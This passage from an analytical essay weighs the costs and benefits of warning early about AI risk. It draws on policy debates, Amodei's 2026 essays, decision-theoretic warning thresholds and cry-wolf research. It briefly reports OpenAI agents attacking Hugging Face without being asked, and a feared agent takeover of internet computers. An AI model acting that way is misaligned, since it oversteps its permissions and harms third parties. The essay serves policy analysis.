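Casper and colleagues were partly answering a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors, who wanted "highly committal" policies to meet a high standard of evidence. Casper's group called the article's milestones unworkably vague and objected that five of its authors had not disclosed their ties to AI companies. In July 2025 Bommasani and a slightly larger group published more specific proposals and disclosed the positions several of them held at companies. They urged governments to encourage testing before release, make large companies disclose more about their safety practices, and monitor harm after release. They also wanted legal protection for outside researchers,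 who risk bans or lawsuits when they probe a model's safeguards in good faith.

The two groups now agree that tobacco and fossil fuel companies exploited uncertainty, and that governments should produce evidence as well as wait for it. They differ mainly over how much to require and what to measure. Casper and colleagues would make independent risk assessments compulsory, while Bommasani's group speaks of incentives for testing. Bommasani's group also wants researchers to concentrate on marginal risk, the danger AI adds beyond what people could already do with tools such as search engines. Casper and colleagues worry that opponents of regulation will use unanswered questions about marginal risk as a reason to do nothing. They also defend using a model's cost or computing power to decide which developers must register, but Bommasani's group warns against relying on such measures alone.

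This agreement is useful to the researcher because a one-in-ten estimate is weak grounds for banning a type of model but ample grounds for asking companies to report what their tests find. Bommasani's co-authors include Narayanan, one of the strongest critics of extinction forecasts, so the request does not depend on accepting the estimate. But a government can collect evidence for years without deciding what would make it act. To address this, Bommasani's group suggests future work on if-then rules.

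### Amodei's growing requests

Amodei raised his demands over three essays in 2026. In January, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he warned that AI might be only one or two years from building its successors without human help. But the main regulation he asked for was modest, consisting of laws that would make companies disclose more about their models and safety work. He thought there was a decent chance that much stronger action would eventually be justified, but said this would require stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger.

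By September, Amodei (2026) thought there was enough evidence to call for companies to improve their models more slowly. *We Must Pace the Frontier* gives two reasons for his change of mind. The first is that since roughly the summer, AI had been advancing "drastically faster", mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second is that in July, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. The attack did little economic damage, but Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a similar group of more capable agents could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

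He also said he had not supported a pause in 2023 because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people much. Researchers would therefore have learned little from studying them for longer. He compared this to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 the models had become worth studying, and he believed that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This is a good argument against pausing early, but not against warning early.

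The September plan had three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

At the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned the plan into an outline for legislation. Amodei wrote that everything was now happening faster and that AI was passing human abilities in one field after another. His outline would require risk assessments, independent testing and outside evaluators inside companies, and would let the government block the training or release of models that posed an unacceptable risk. It would also make companies wait, initially for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable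 model to improve its successors. He still called a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new leading model for research on improving later ones. It also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company mainly wanted time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how well its aims match what its developers intend. No incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause nine months earlier, but it briefly paused this part of its work under a standard it had recently set for itself.

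Matching requests to evidence helped Amodei in one respect, because he could point to a real attack. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both responded favourably to the September essay. But Karpf also noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to go public, and he objected to letting the industry police itself. By December, Amodei's proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic, according to Terry (2026) in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*.

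Amodei would have been easier to believe if he had said in January exactly what would change his mind. "Stronger evidence" is too general for anyone to check. If he had said that an unprompted attack by AI agents would lead him to call for a slowdown, his critics could still have questioned his plan, but they would have had less reason to suspect his timing.

Other critics thought the steps were far too small. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used a model of AI progress built by his group, the AI Futures Project, to estimate how much time each would gain:

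| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90-day wait, from January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

In Lifland's model, the six-week training delay would put off dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because other research continues meanwhile. He thinks this is a slight underestimate. All these figures are medians with wide uncertainty. He welcomed the waiting periods, partly as practice, but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, which would require an agreement with China. He wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate that agreement.

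A simpler calculation by the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, gives a total delay of 84 days. He assumes that Anthropic will build six more generations of its Claude models before losing the ability to stop them, and that each wait will delay everything by the full 14 days. He compares Amodei to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows down slightly when he ought to stop.

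By the same method, waits of 60 to 90 days would gain 12 to 18 months, close to the year or two Amodei said he wanted. Lifland's estimate is much lower because researchers can keep working with older models during each wait. If Lifland is right, even the law Amodei proposes would gain much less time than Amodei wanted.

Häggström believes that Anthropic should stop on its own and tell the public why, whatever its competitors do. Karnofsky argued in February that a company that did this would lose its place to less careful rivals and persuade nobody. His claim that it would persuade nobody is weaker since the July attack, which gave people a concrete reason to take such a step seriously. Altman and Musk have made favourable remarks, but they gave up nothing by doing so, and the remarks do not show that their companies would stop too.

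The most awkward objection to raising demands gradually is that Amodei's own dates leave little time for it. He feared that AI agents could take over much of the internet during a period that begins in March 2027, less than four months after he published his outline for a law.

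## What the answer depends on, with a worked calculation

Most of the disagreement about early warning is over four quantities: how often people heed early and late warnings, how much credibility a warner loses when a warning proves premature, how much harm people can avert with long and short lead times, and how much harm needless preparation does. Clark expects officials to struggle to act on an early warning and worries about laws that outlast their purpose. Yudkowsky doubts that any clear sign will come in time for a late warning. They could agree on the calculation below and still disagree about which numbers to use in it.

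### The simple threshold

Suppose an audience heeds every warning. Preparing costs C and averts a loss of L if the danger is real, which has probability p. Preparing is worthwhile when

p × L > C, or equivalently p > C/L

*The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) applies this rule, which meteorologists use to value forecasts, to the fable. Each shout costs six villagers an hour's work at $10 an hour, or $60 in total. A wolf that kills three sheep worth $200 each costs the village $600. The ratio of cost to loss (C/L) is therefore 0.1, and the boy should shout whenever he puts the chance of a wolf above 10%. (Grace's ratio of a hundred to one puts the threshold at 1%.) Even if he judges the chances well, up to nine in ten of his shouts could be false alarms.

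C is the cost of whatever the warner asks people to do, so each request has its own threshold. If preparation would avert 80% of the harm, the researcher's one-in-ten estimate justifies any measure that costs less than 8% of that harm.

The simple rule ignores timing. Blum and Paté-Cornell (2018), in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, model an intelligence analyst who repeatedly chooses between alerting a decision maker and waiting for another signal. An alert that comes too late for the planned response counts as a miss. They illustrate the model with the attack on Pearl Harbor and find that even the Japanese fleet's radio silence carried considerable information, which people misread at the time. An analyst can therefore learn a lot by waiting, but should stop waiting once the response needs all the time that remains. The researcher can't tell when that point comes, because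 they don't know when the danger will arrive or how long governments will need to respond.

### An audience with its own costs

Blum and Paté-Cornell assume that the analyst and the decision maker have the same preferences. A researcher warning about AI can't count on that. Suppose the researcher thinks the harm would be 100 times as great as the cost of preparing. A minister, who would take the political blame for preparing this year and might be out of office before the disaster, treats it as only five times as great. Preparing is then worthwhile to the researcher if the chance of disaster is above 1%, but to the minister only if it is above 20%. The researcher would therefore have good reason to warn of a 10% chance, and the minister would see no reason to act on it. After several such warnings, the minister may stop reading the researcher's messages and miss one that gives a 40% chance.

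The minister in this example already understands the odds, so explaining them again won't help. The researcher could instead ask for a less demanding measure, which would lower the minister's threshold for acting.

Roulston and Smith give a formal version of the problem. They call the probability that people act on a warning the compliance rate, q, which is the same as the heeding rate. When a forecaster issues a warning, the expected cost is

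qC + (1 − q)pL

The first part is the cost of protection when people comply, and the second is the expected loss when they don't. If q never changes, the best threshold is still C/L. Warnings are less useful when the audience ignores half of them, but the forecaster should issue them at the same threshold.

The result changes if people comply less as false alarms become more common. A forecaster should then hold back some warnings that pass the simple test, so that people take the others more seriously. In Roulston and Smith's simplest case, the compliance rate equals the threshold, so a forecaster who warns only at 60% or above gets 60% compliance. If all forecast probabilities are equally common and preparing costs almost nothing, the best threshold is about 58%. The UK's Met Office used a similar figure, 60%, for its early warnings of severe weather.

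If the audience is more tolerant and preparation costs a hundredth of the loss, the best threshold for warning is about 30%, thirty times the simple threshold of 1%. In this example, about 40% of people would comply with a forecaster who warned at 1%, compared with 79% for one who waited for 30%. The higher threshold cuts the average total cost by more than half.

Taken literally, these results imply that the researcher should keep quiet at a probability of one in ten, but they come from cases in which confident forecasts are common. When such forecasts are rare and the audience is intolerant of false alarms, raising the threshold saves less than 5%, because the forecaster can rarely give a warning that people would believe. A loss of control over AI looks more like this, since forecasters may be unable to put its probability at 60% while there is still time to prepare. Roulston and Smith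 also assumed, rather than measured, how compliance falls with false alarms, and they describe the real relationship as poorly understood.

They don't ultimately recommend a high threshold. A forecaster who can only warn or stay silent has to guess what everyone stands to lose and how many false alarms they will tolerate, while one who states the probability lets people apply their own thresholds. In a laboratory game, Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, found that false alarms did more harm to flat recommendations than to stated probabilities. Even so, listeners may not weigh false alarms against missed dangers as the formula requires. In an experiment for *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality*, Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee (2026) asked people how much they would pay for warning signals of different quality. Their choices fitted a rule of thumb that treats the two errors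 alike.

### A worked example

The simple threshold compares warning with silence, but most people who favour waiting intend to warn later. The following example compares warning now with warning later. All its numbers are invented, and it starts with the case where the danger is real.

Suppose an audience has a 30% chance of heeding an early warning, and acting on it would avert 80% of the harm. The audience has a 90% chance of heeding a late warning, given after some clear sign of danger, but acting then would avert only 30% of the harm. Someone who waits can expect to avert 0.9 × 0.3 = 27% of the harm. Someone who warns only once, early, can expect to avert 0.3 × 0.8 = 24%.

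The warner could also speak at both times. Suppose the early warning, if ignored, makes the warner less credible, so that the audience heeds the late one with probability 0.6 instead of 0.9. The expected share of harm averted is then

0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.366

Warning twice is therefore better than waiting, even though it costs the warner a third of their later influence. But if late action could avert 70% of the harm, waiting would be better:

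| Plan | Harm averted if late action averts 30% | Harm averted if late action averts 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Wait, then warn | 27% | 63% |
| Warn early only | 24% | 24% |
| Warn at both times | 36.6% | 53.4% |

The two plans tie when late action averts half the harm. So two people who agree about everything else could reach opposite conclusions because one thinks a government could fix most of the problem in six months and the other thinks it could fix very little.

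How much credibility matters also depends on how much harm late action can avert. If late action averts 30% of the harm, waiting is the better plan only if an early warning would cut the late heeding rate from 0.9 to below about 0.14. If it averts 70%, waiting is better once the rate drops below about 0.8. A warner who could word the early warning carefully enough to keep the rate above that level should still give it.

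So far the example has assumed that a clear sign always comes before the harm. Suppose instead that the chance of a sign is only one in two, and that without one nobody gives or heeds a late warning. Even if late action could avert 70% of the harm, waiting would avert 31.5% on average, and warning twice would avert 38.7%. Waiting is better only if the chance of a timely sign is above about 71%, and with AI the first clear sign may be the disaster itself.

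### When the danger is not real

A researcher who puts the chance of danger at one in ten also has to consider the other nine cases. This example has ten separate dangers, each with a one in ten chance of being real, and one turns out to be real. Each would do 1,000 units of harm if real, and preparing for one has a downside of 20 units. Late action averts 30% of the harm, the figure that favoured warning early. Every early warning easily passes the simple threshold, because it has a one in ten chance of averting 800 units of harm, an average of 80, against a downside of 20.

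In the one case where the danger is real, warning twice averts 366 units of harm and waiting averts 270, a gain of 96. In the nine cases where it isn't, the audience heeds the early warning 30% of the time and wastes 20 units each time it does, for an expected total of 54. Those who wait waste nothing on these nine cases, because they never see a clear sign of danger and so never ask anyone to prepare. Preparing for the real danger takes nearly the same resources under both plans.

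That leaves the loss of trust. Suppose each of the nine false alarms makes the audience less likely to heed one later warning about some other danger, which also has a one in ten chance of being real and would also do 1,000 units of harm. If the heeding rate for that warning falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the expected loss is 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 1,000 = 9 units per false alarm, or 81 in total. The table compares this with a milder case in which the rate falls only to 0.8:

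| Effect of warning twice instead of waiting | Heeding rate falls to 0.6 | Heeding rate falls to 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Extra harm averted in the real case | +96 | +138 |
| Preparation wasted on the other nine | −54 | −54 |
| Harm from weaker responses to other dangers | −81 | −27 |
| Balance | −39 | +57 |

Lost trust counts twice because it weakens both the late warning about the real danger and warnings about everything else. A fairly small change in how much trust people lose is enough to reverse the answer. Asking for less preparation also improves the balance. In the harsher case, reducing the burden of preparing from 20 units to 5 would raise the balance from −39 to slightly above zero.

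A large enough AI disaster would make the preparation wasted on a false alarm trivial, but it wouldn't always outweigh the lost trust, though people who expect such a disaster sometimes argue that it outweighs any false alarm. If every harm in the harsher case were ten times as great, warning twice would avert an extra 960 units of harm and waste 54 on preparation, but weaker responses to other dangers would add 810 units of harm, leaving a net gain of only 96. If only the AI disaster were ten times as great and the other dangers stayed the same size, the net gain would be 825. So the size of the disaster settles whether to warn early only if the later warnings that people might ignore concern much smaller dangers, rather than the same disaster.

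Flood forecasters face this problem too. In a simulation in *Socio-meteorology* (2021), forecasters did best with a fairly high threshold for issuing warnings, even when preparing for a flood cost nothing and their predictions were accurate. Each false alarm carried an "implicit cost" because people who had lost trust prepared less for later floods and suffered more damage.

Someone who takes this downside seriously may be tempted to overstate or understate the risk. *Warning Against Recurring Risks* models a public agency, such as the World Health Organization, that wants people to respond well now and to trust its later warnings. In the model, an agency with a poor reputation plays down threats, one with a strong reputation sometimes exaggerates them, and only one with a middling reputation fully discloses what it knows. Listeners who suspect this have good reason to adjust any number they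 hear. The researcher would do better to change the warning's timing, audience or request and still give the probability as one in ten.

### Keeping options open

The calculation treats each plan as fixed from the start. In practice people learn as they go, so a choice they can reverse later is worth more than one they can't. Arrow and Fisher made this point about activities that might damage the natural environment, and concluded that uncertainty about the damage will often justify some restriction of the activity (*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, 1974).

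Option value is the extra amount someone can expect to gain by deciding after learning more. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, illustrates it with a forest that the owner could clear for farming. If the owner waits and the forest proves valuable, perhaps because of its genetic resources, keeping it yields 320 in total and clearing it yields 140. If it proves ordinary, keeping it yields 60 and clearing it still yields 140. An owner who waits can therefore keep the forest in the first case and clear it in the second, but clearing it at once removes that choice. Fisher (1997) explains in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* that option value exists only if the owner will learn something by waiting and can still act on it.

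Both sides of the AI debate can use this argument. Someone who thinks a loss of control would be permanent will want to restrict AI early, just as the owner holds off clearing the forest. But if nobody can undo laws and agencies, as Clark fears, the same reasoning favours waiting to regulate.

*Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2001) shows how close the choice between acting now and waiting can be. A government can spend an unrecoverable $2 billion to end a source of pollution. The pollution does $20 of harm per ton each year, and after ten years the figure will change to either $10 or $30, with equal probability. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis favours acting now by $0.5 billion, but waiting ten years and acting only if the harm rises to $30 is better still, by $87 million. If the pollution disperses at 1% a year instead of 2%, the damage lasts longer and acting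 at once is better by $162 million.

Pindyck also finds that greater uncertainty can favour waiting. If the later figure is either $0 or $40, the average is unchanged but the advantage of waiting grows to $506 million, because the government would have more reason to regret spending the $2 billion if the pollution proved harmless. This is a serious objection to treating uncertainty about AI as a reason to act at once. But in his example, a government that waits can still stop the pollution after ten years. A government that waited ten years to deal with an AI system outside human control might be unable to stop it.

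The answer also depends on how people learn about AI's risks. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that society learns about a technology's risks as time passes, and conclude that it should adopt the technology gradually. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes that regulators discover harms only when people use AI in practice. Faster adoption then reveals problems sooner, and may be worthwhile even for a planner who expects AI to do more harm than good. The case for speed is weaker if people can't stop using AI once a harm appears, though such a planner may still do best to allow some early adoption.

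Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for both kinds of learning. They favour a cap on how fast a company may scale up a technology, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives. Going slowly preserves the choice to stop and gives people time to develop protections. The rule works well even if the regulator doesn't know how much the company has learned in private. Their model covers only one company, so it doesn't address Karnofsky's worry about less careful rivals.

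Warning publicly and staying silent both have consequences the researcher can't undo. The researcher can't take back a public warning once newspapers have printed it, though a damaged reputation may recover. A researcher who stays silent can still speak next year with better evidence, but that year of lead time is lost for good. A private warning that asks for better tests reduces both problems, because it starts some preparation and leaves the researcher free to say more or less later.

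These refinements may matter less than the basic numbers. The OECD's chapter cites research on tropical forests in Costa Rica, where option value justified keeping more forest but affected the decision much less than ordinary questions about what the forest was worth. The answer in the worked example also depended on basic numbers, namely how much late action could achieve and how far trust fell after a false alarm.

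## How much credibility a premature warning costs

In the worked example, warning twice beat waiting when a false alarm cut the rate at which later warnings were heeded from 0.9 to 0.8, but not when it cut the rate to 0.6. The two strategies break even at a rate of about 0.68. So if the example's other numbers are right, the researcher should warn early unless a false alarm would reduce their later influence by more than about a quarter.

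People who might give a warning often fear that a false alarm would lose them a lot of credibility. The best evidence on how audiences actually respond comes from weather forecasting, where false alarms are common enough that researchers can count them.

### What warners fear

In 2024 Lucius Caviola, Matt Coleman, Christoph Winter and Joshua Lewis reported ten studies, with 5,342 participants, on why people hesitate to warn about unlikely disasters. In one of them, 397 Americans imagined being experts who saw a 5% chance of an extremely dangerous new virus within three years. They could warn society and recommend spending $10 billion on a vaccine, which would prevent all the harm but go to waste if the virus never appeared. Half would give the warning under their own names and half anonymously. The researchers assured both groups that decision makers would take the warning seriously.

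Participants rated how likely they were to warn on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 4.56 if the public would know their names and 5.25 if it would not. Their worry about blame averaged 4.12 if they would be publicly named and 2.90 if not. Fear of blame therefore made people more reluctant to warn, but the average participant still leaned slightly towards doing so. None of them had a career at stake, so real experts may fear blame more.

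Another study tested whether low odds were the cause by having 539 Americans imagine warning of a storm. Some read that the storm had a 1% chance of coming but could kill 100 million people, and others that it had a 99% chance and would kill one million. The expected deaths were almost equal, but participants with the unlikely storm worried more about blame (4.39 against 3.65) and were more willing to give up a quarter of a month's income to stay anonymous (3.67 against 3.24). A sample of 498 elected local officials in the United States, asked about a threat to local revenue, also cared more about anonymity when the threat was unlikely but severe.

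AI researchers share this fear. The team asked 500 authors from leading machine learning conferences to imagine warning society and the government about risks from advanced AI over the next five years. They worried more about being criticized for warning of an unlikely but major danger than for warning of a likely but smaller one (3.56 versus 2.96), although both dangers were equally important to prepare for. The researcher with the one-in-ten estimate would be giving the kind of warning they worried about more.

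The fear of losing credibility has some basis. A bet that pays $10 if a die shows a four and loses $1 if it doesn't is worth taking, although it loses five times out of six. After a loss, onlookers tend to call taking the bet a bad decision, a mistake known as outcome bias. Caviola and his colleagues found that people make the same mistake about warnings, judging the decision to warn less justifiable when the danger doesn't occur. Even judges and lawyers did so, though their work often requires them to assess a decision by what the person making it knew at the time.

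Participants were much more willing to warn of an unlikely disaster if others had already done so, because they would not take the blame alone. The team's simulation showed how this could start a cascade, in which the most worried people speak first and make it easier for others to follow. When a danger did not appear, participants trusted the warner more and blamed them less if the warning had included how likely the danger was.

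These results measure blame, which matters to a warner's career. But people who blame a forecaster for a false alarm may still take shelter at the next warning, so researchers have to study whether people act on later warnings to learn how much influence a warner loses.

### Tornado warnings

About three in four tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms. The rate varies by area, so researchers can compare how people behave where false alarms are more and less common.

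The most worrying result comes from *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009), a study of tornadoes between 1986 and 2004. After allowing for other differences between the tornadoes, Simmons and Sutter found that they killed between 12% and 29% more people and injured between 14% and 32% more where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher, a fairly ordinary difference between areas. False alarms affected casualties about as much as lead time did. Simmons and Sutter concluded that the National Weather Service could not save lives by issuing more warnings to catch more tornadoes, or fewer to avoid false alarms.

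This supports the view that false alarms can cancel out the benefit of warning early. But Simmons and Sutter counted casualties and could not tell whether the victims had ignored a warning. In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues looked at behaviour more directly by interviewing people within a month of severe weather in their county. People did less to protect themselves in counties with more false alarms. They estimate that a rise of ten percentage points in the share of false alarms lowers the odds of taking action by about 18%. If half the residents would otherwise have acted, about 45% would still do so.

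*Cry Wolf Effect?*, by Lim, Liu and Egnoto, found no such decline. They surveyed about 4,000 people in the southeastern United States in 2016 and compared their answers with their counties' warning records. The share of false alarms did not predict whether people said they had acted on a warning. People who believed false alarms were common were slightly more likely to say they had acted.

When a tornado warning proved false, participants mostly reported relief and gratitude, and no more anger than during the warning. 58% said that after a false alarm they would be more likely to listen to later warnings and follow directions, while 38% said they would second-guess later warnings. People may overstate how well they would respond, so these figures are weaker evidence than the casualty records.

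The two surveys disagree by more than chance would explain. Lim and colleagues' margin of error is narrow enough to rule out a decline as steep as the one Trainor and colleagues reported. One possible reason is that Trainor and colleagues asked about a very recent event, while Lim and colleagues relied on older memories. Another is that places with many false alarms differ in ways neither team measured. Tornadoes there may be weaker or briefer, for example, which would give residents good reason to stay calm.

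In both studies, people had little idea how often warnings were false. In most of the areas that Trainor and colleagues studied, more than half of warnings were false, yet 65% of respondents rated the frequency of false alarms at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale. In one pair of surveys by Lim and colleagues, the average participant put the share at 39%, when it was about 87%. The National Weather Service does not announce afterwards that a warning was false, and hardly anyone keeps count. A record that people don't know probably doesn't change their behaviour very much, although false alarms might weaken their habits without their noticing.

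### Experiments with money at stake

Experimenters can avoid these problems by choosing at random who receives more false alarms. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, had students decide whether to salt a town's roads to prevent ice. Salting cost $1,000 a night in play money, and failing to salt before a freeze cost $5,000. A computer aid advised the students, and the experimenters varied how readily it recommended salting. They also gave some students the probability of freezing.

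LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, a doctoral thesis, gives the full results for 354 students. A compliance score of 1.00 means that students followed the aid no more closely than if they had never seen its advice:

| Chance of freezing at which the aid advised salting | Share of that advice that proved false | Average trust (1 to 6) | Compliance score |
|---|---|---|---|
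| 10% | 68% | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 64% | 2.63 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 60% | 2.74 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 53% | 2.76 | 1.00 |

Students trusted the aid less as false alarms became more common, but the changes were small. The most cautious aid advised salting only when the chance of freezing was 40% or above. Students trusted it most, but it had no influence on their decisions, and it had missed 11 of the 18 freezing nights. Someone who waits for strong evidence before warning about AI may similarly gain people's respect without being much use to them.

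Roulston and Smith suggested that forecasters could win back compliance by raising their threshold for warning. The students' results give that idea little support. The best policy was to salt whenever the chance of a freeze reached 20%. Raising the aid's threshold from 20% to 30% saved students who saw only its advice about $16 a night, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Keeping the threshold at 20% and also telling students the probability saved about $59 and made them more likely to follow the advice. According to Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015), the study's two researchers concluded that false alarms may be "a subtle contributing factor" when people ignore weather warnings.

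Stating a low probability can make people less likely to act, even when action is justified. In an earlier experiment in the thesis, salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of freezing was above about 17%. When the chance was between 17% and 23%, students who saw the probability salted less often than those who saw only the forecast temperature. A researcher who says "one in ten" may therefore keep people's trust for later warnings but persuade fewer of them to act on this one. The researcher could also say what action the probability justifies, since LeClerc found that students made the best decisions when they had both the odds and a recommendation.

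*False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices* (Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel, 2023) used a larger experiment to measure how long the damage lasts. In it, 2,000 people in the United Kingdom played a game of ten rounds, each representing a season. In every round, players saw the probability of extreme weather, with a warning if it was 60% or higher, and decided how much of a 500-point budget to spend on protection. One group received accurate forecasts for nine rounds, and about 25% of its warnings proved false. A second group received forecasts that exaggerated the danger, and about 58% of its warnings proved false.

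When a warning came in the tenth round, players who had received the exaggerated forecasts offered 305 points on average, and those who had received accurate ones offered 330. About three extra false alarms had therefore reduced offers by roughly 8%, which is a small effect by the usual standards of psychology. Players in both groups still offered more when the stated danger was higher, and that effect was much larger. But the effect of false alarms lasted, and those in the first three rounds reduced offers in the tenth about as much as more recent ones did.

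A third group received forecasts that understated the danger and so missed many extreme seasons. These players ended up trusting their forecasts less than players with accurate forecasts did, even though they spent more on protection. So a forecaster can also lose trust by failing to warn, and an expert who keeps quiet about AI could too.

### A rare danger with no feedback

These experiments are encouraging for early warners, but warnings about AI differ from weather forecasts in several ways. Tornado warnings come true about a quarter of the time, and in the road-salting experiment about a third of the aid's advice to salt proved right even at its most alarmist, so people could learn that the warnings had some value. Most warnings of one-in-ten dangers never come true, even when they are well judged, so an audience might wait many years to see one proved right.

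A warning's credibility also depends on how long it takes to check. A tornado warning expires within hours, but people who hear a warning about the next three years may spend that time unsure whether it is false. In the meantime, they will judge it by what they think of the person who gave it, and people disagree more about AI researchers' motives for issuing warnings than about the National Weather Service's.

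Acting on a weather warning also usually means spending an hour in a basement or losing a few points in a game. A government that slows down AI companies gives up far more, so its voters may be angrier if nothing happens.

When Trainor and colleagues asked people what a false alarm was, 41% described an event that did not happen as predicted, and 35% described a warning given without good cause. Many people evidently distinguish an honest mistake from a baseless warning. This may help researchers who publish their reasons, because people are more likely to see their false alarms as honest mistakes.

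The few cases of repeated warnings about rare disasters support different conclusions. In Carnation, Washington, the siren that warns of a dam failure has gone off by mistake so many times that some residents now doubt it. One told Nautilus that if it sounded again she "would have waited to try to figure out whether it was real", which might leave her too little time to escape a flood. But these alarms were malfunctions with no danger behind them, so they resemble an invented warning more than a well-judged one.

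Volcano warnings are a more hopeful comparison. In 1976 officials in Guadeloupe evacuated people from around La Soufrière, but the disaster they feared did not happen. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* reports that later reviewers judged the evacuation justified, whereas failures to warn before eruptions in Colombia, Japan and New Zealand brought lasting criticism. Everyone can see that a rumbling volcano is a reason for fear, and Caviola and his colleagues found that people are more willing to warn when they have such objective evidence. An AI researcher with only suggestive test results has less to point to if the predicted harm does not arrive on time.

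### The reception of Jacob Coxon's warning

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years training models there and at OpenAI, and he wrote that the people building AI believed "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". The post had more than 150 million views by 10 September. In an interview with TIME, which The Bhutanese republished as *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, he said he had concluded that progress was speeding up and was not under control, though no single breakthrough had prompted him to leave.

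The decade has not ended, so nobody can yet say that the warning was premature. Its reception gives some idea of how much other people's earlier warnings had hurt Coxon's credibility, but it can't show how much more Coxon would lose if the date turned out to be wrong.

The clearest accusation of crying wolf came from Pull the Plug, a campaign group that wants AI regulated. In its article *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, Jones (2026) complained that technology executives had for years predicted mass unemployment, unimaginable risks and loss of control, and that "none of that has come to pass". Jones also wrote that Coxon offered no evidence, and that readers can no longer tell a real catastrophe from preparations for a stock market listing.

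Jones's list of failures is a strange one to hold against Coxon. It includes Bill Gates's 2004 promise to end spam within two years, Mark Zuckerberg's plans for the metaverse and Elon Musk's forecast of a man on Mars. These were boasts rather than warnings, and Coxon made none of them. Jones judges people in the technology industry by their collective record, so someone who warns about AI is held responsible for the industry's broken promises as well as its false alarms. Jones also thinks that AI poses serious risks to infrastructure and could help someone build a biological weapon, and that exaggeration makes the public take these risks less seriously.

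Others objected mainly to the motive. In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026), who studies media at Boston College, recalls the March 2023 open letter in which researchers and executives called for a pause on developing more powerful AI. Hundreds of billions of dollars of investment followed. Serazio argues that a company gains by seeming to own a technology powerful enough to end civilization. Coxon had written that this was "not a marketing stunt", but Serazio answers that a sincere warning can still work as an advertisement, whether or not the speaker intends it.

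Coxon had a good reply to the cruder version of this charge. He told Axios that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares were due to vest, so he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. That does not answer Serazio, whose argument is about the effect of the words, not the speaker's financial motives. But Serazio's argument applies to every warning from inside the industry, true or false, so it cannot help an official decide which ones to believe.

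Musk's reaction suggests that a warning's credibility depends heavily on who gives it. According to Specht (2026), in *Who owns the AI alarm?*, Musk dismissed warnings from a departing Anthropic researcher as a "psy op" (a campaign of psychological manipulation), but days later agreed with a similarly alarming essay by Amodei. Specht also suspects the executives' motives, and points out that Amodei published shortly before Anthropic's expected stock market listing. Even so, an index of American semiconductor shares fell more than 5% in one session after Amodei, Altman and Musk had spoken. The fall shows that people with money at stake were still listening to warnings about AI, though they may have feared a slowdown in spending on chips more than a catastrophe.

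The most careful objection, made by Davila Montenegro (2026) in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, was about evidence. Coxon had said that AI "could" kill everyone by 2030, but a reader who sees that repeated as a deadline may take it for established science. To defend a date, a forecaster would have to argue separately that dangerous abilities will exist by then, that someone will deploy them, that they will defeat the safeguards and that nobody will survive. Davila Montenegro, a physicist, doesn't regard a financial interest as proof of insincerity. He also accepts that a credible mechanism of severe harm can justify precautions before anyone can quantify it.

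Forlini, who had asked what readers were supposed to do, began with "another day, another doomsday AI post". He was tired of how many warnings there were, whether or not they were true. Mueller came closest to complaining only about failed prophecies, but most of his examples were predictions about war.

Earlier false alarms about AI were only part of the problem. Waiting would help with missing evidence if better evidence arrived. But it would not reduce suspicion about motives, because a researcher at an AI company will face the same suspicion in 2029 as in 2026, and may own more of the company's shares by then.

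The views of a few commentators don't show what the public thinks. Jones claims that people increasingly don't know what to believe, but cites no poll. The article does cite a figure of 89% public support for regulating AI, but people could support regulation because they trust the experts who warn about AI or because they distrust everyone who makes it. Pollsters could settle the question by asking the same people, now and at the end of the decade, whether they believe such warnings.

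### The size of the loss

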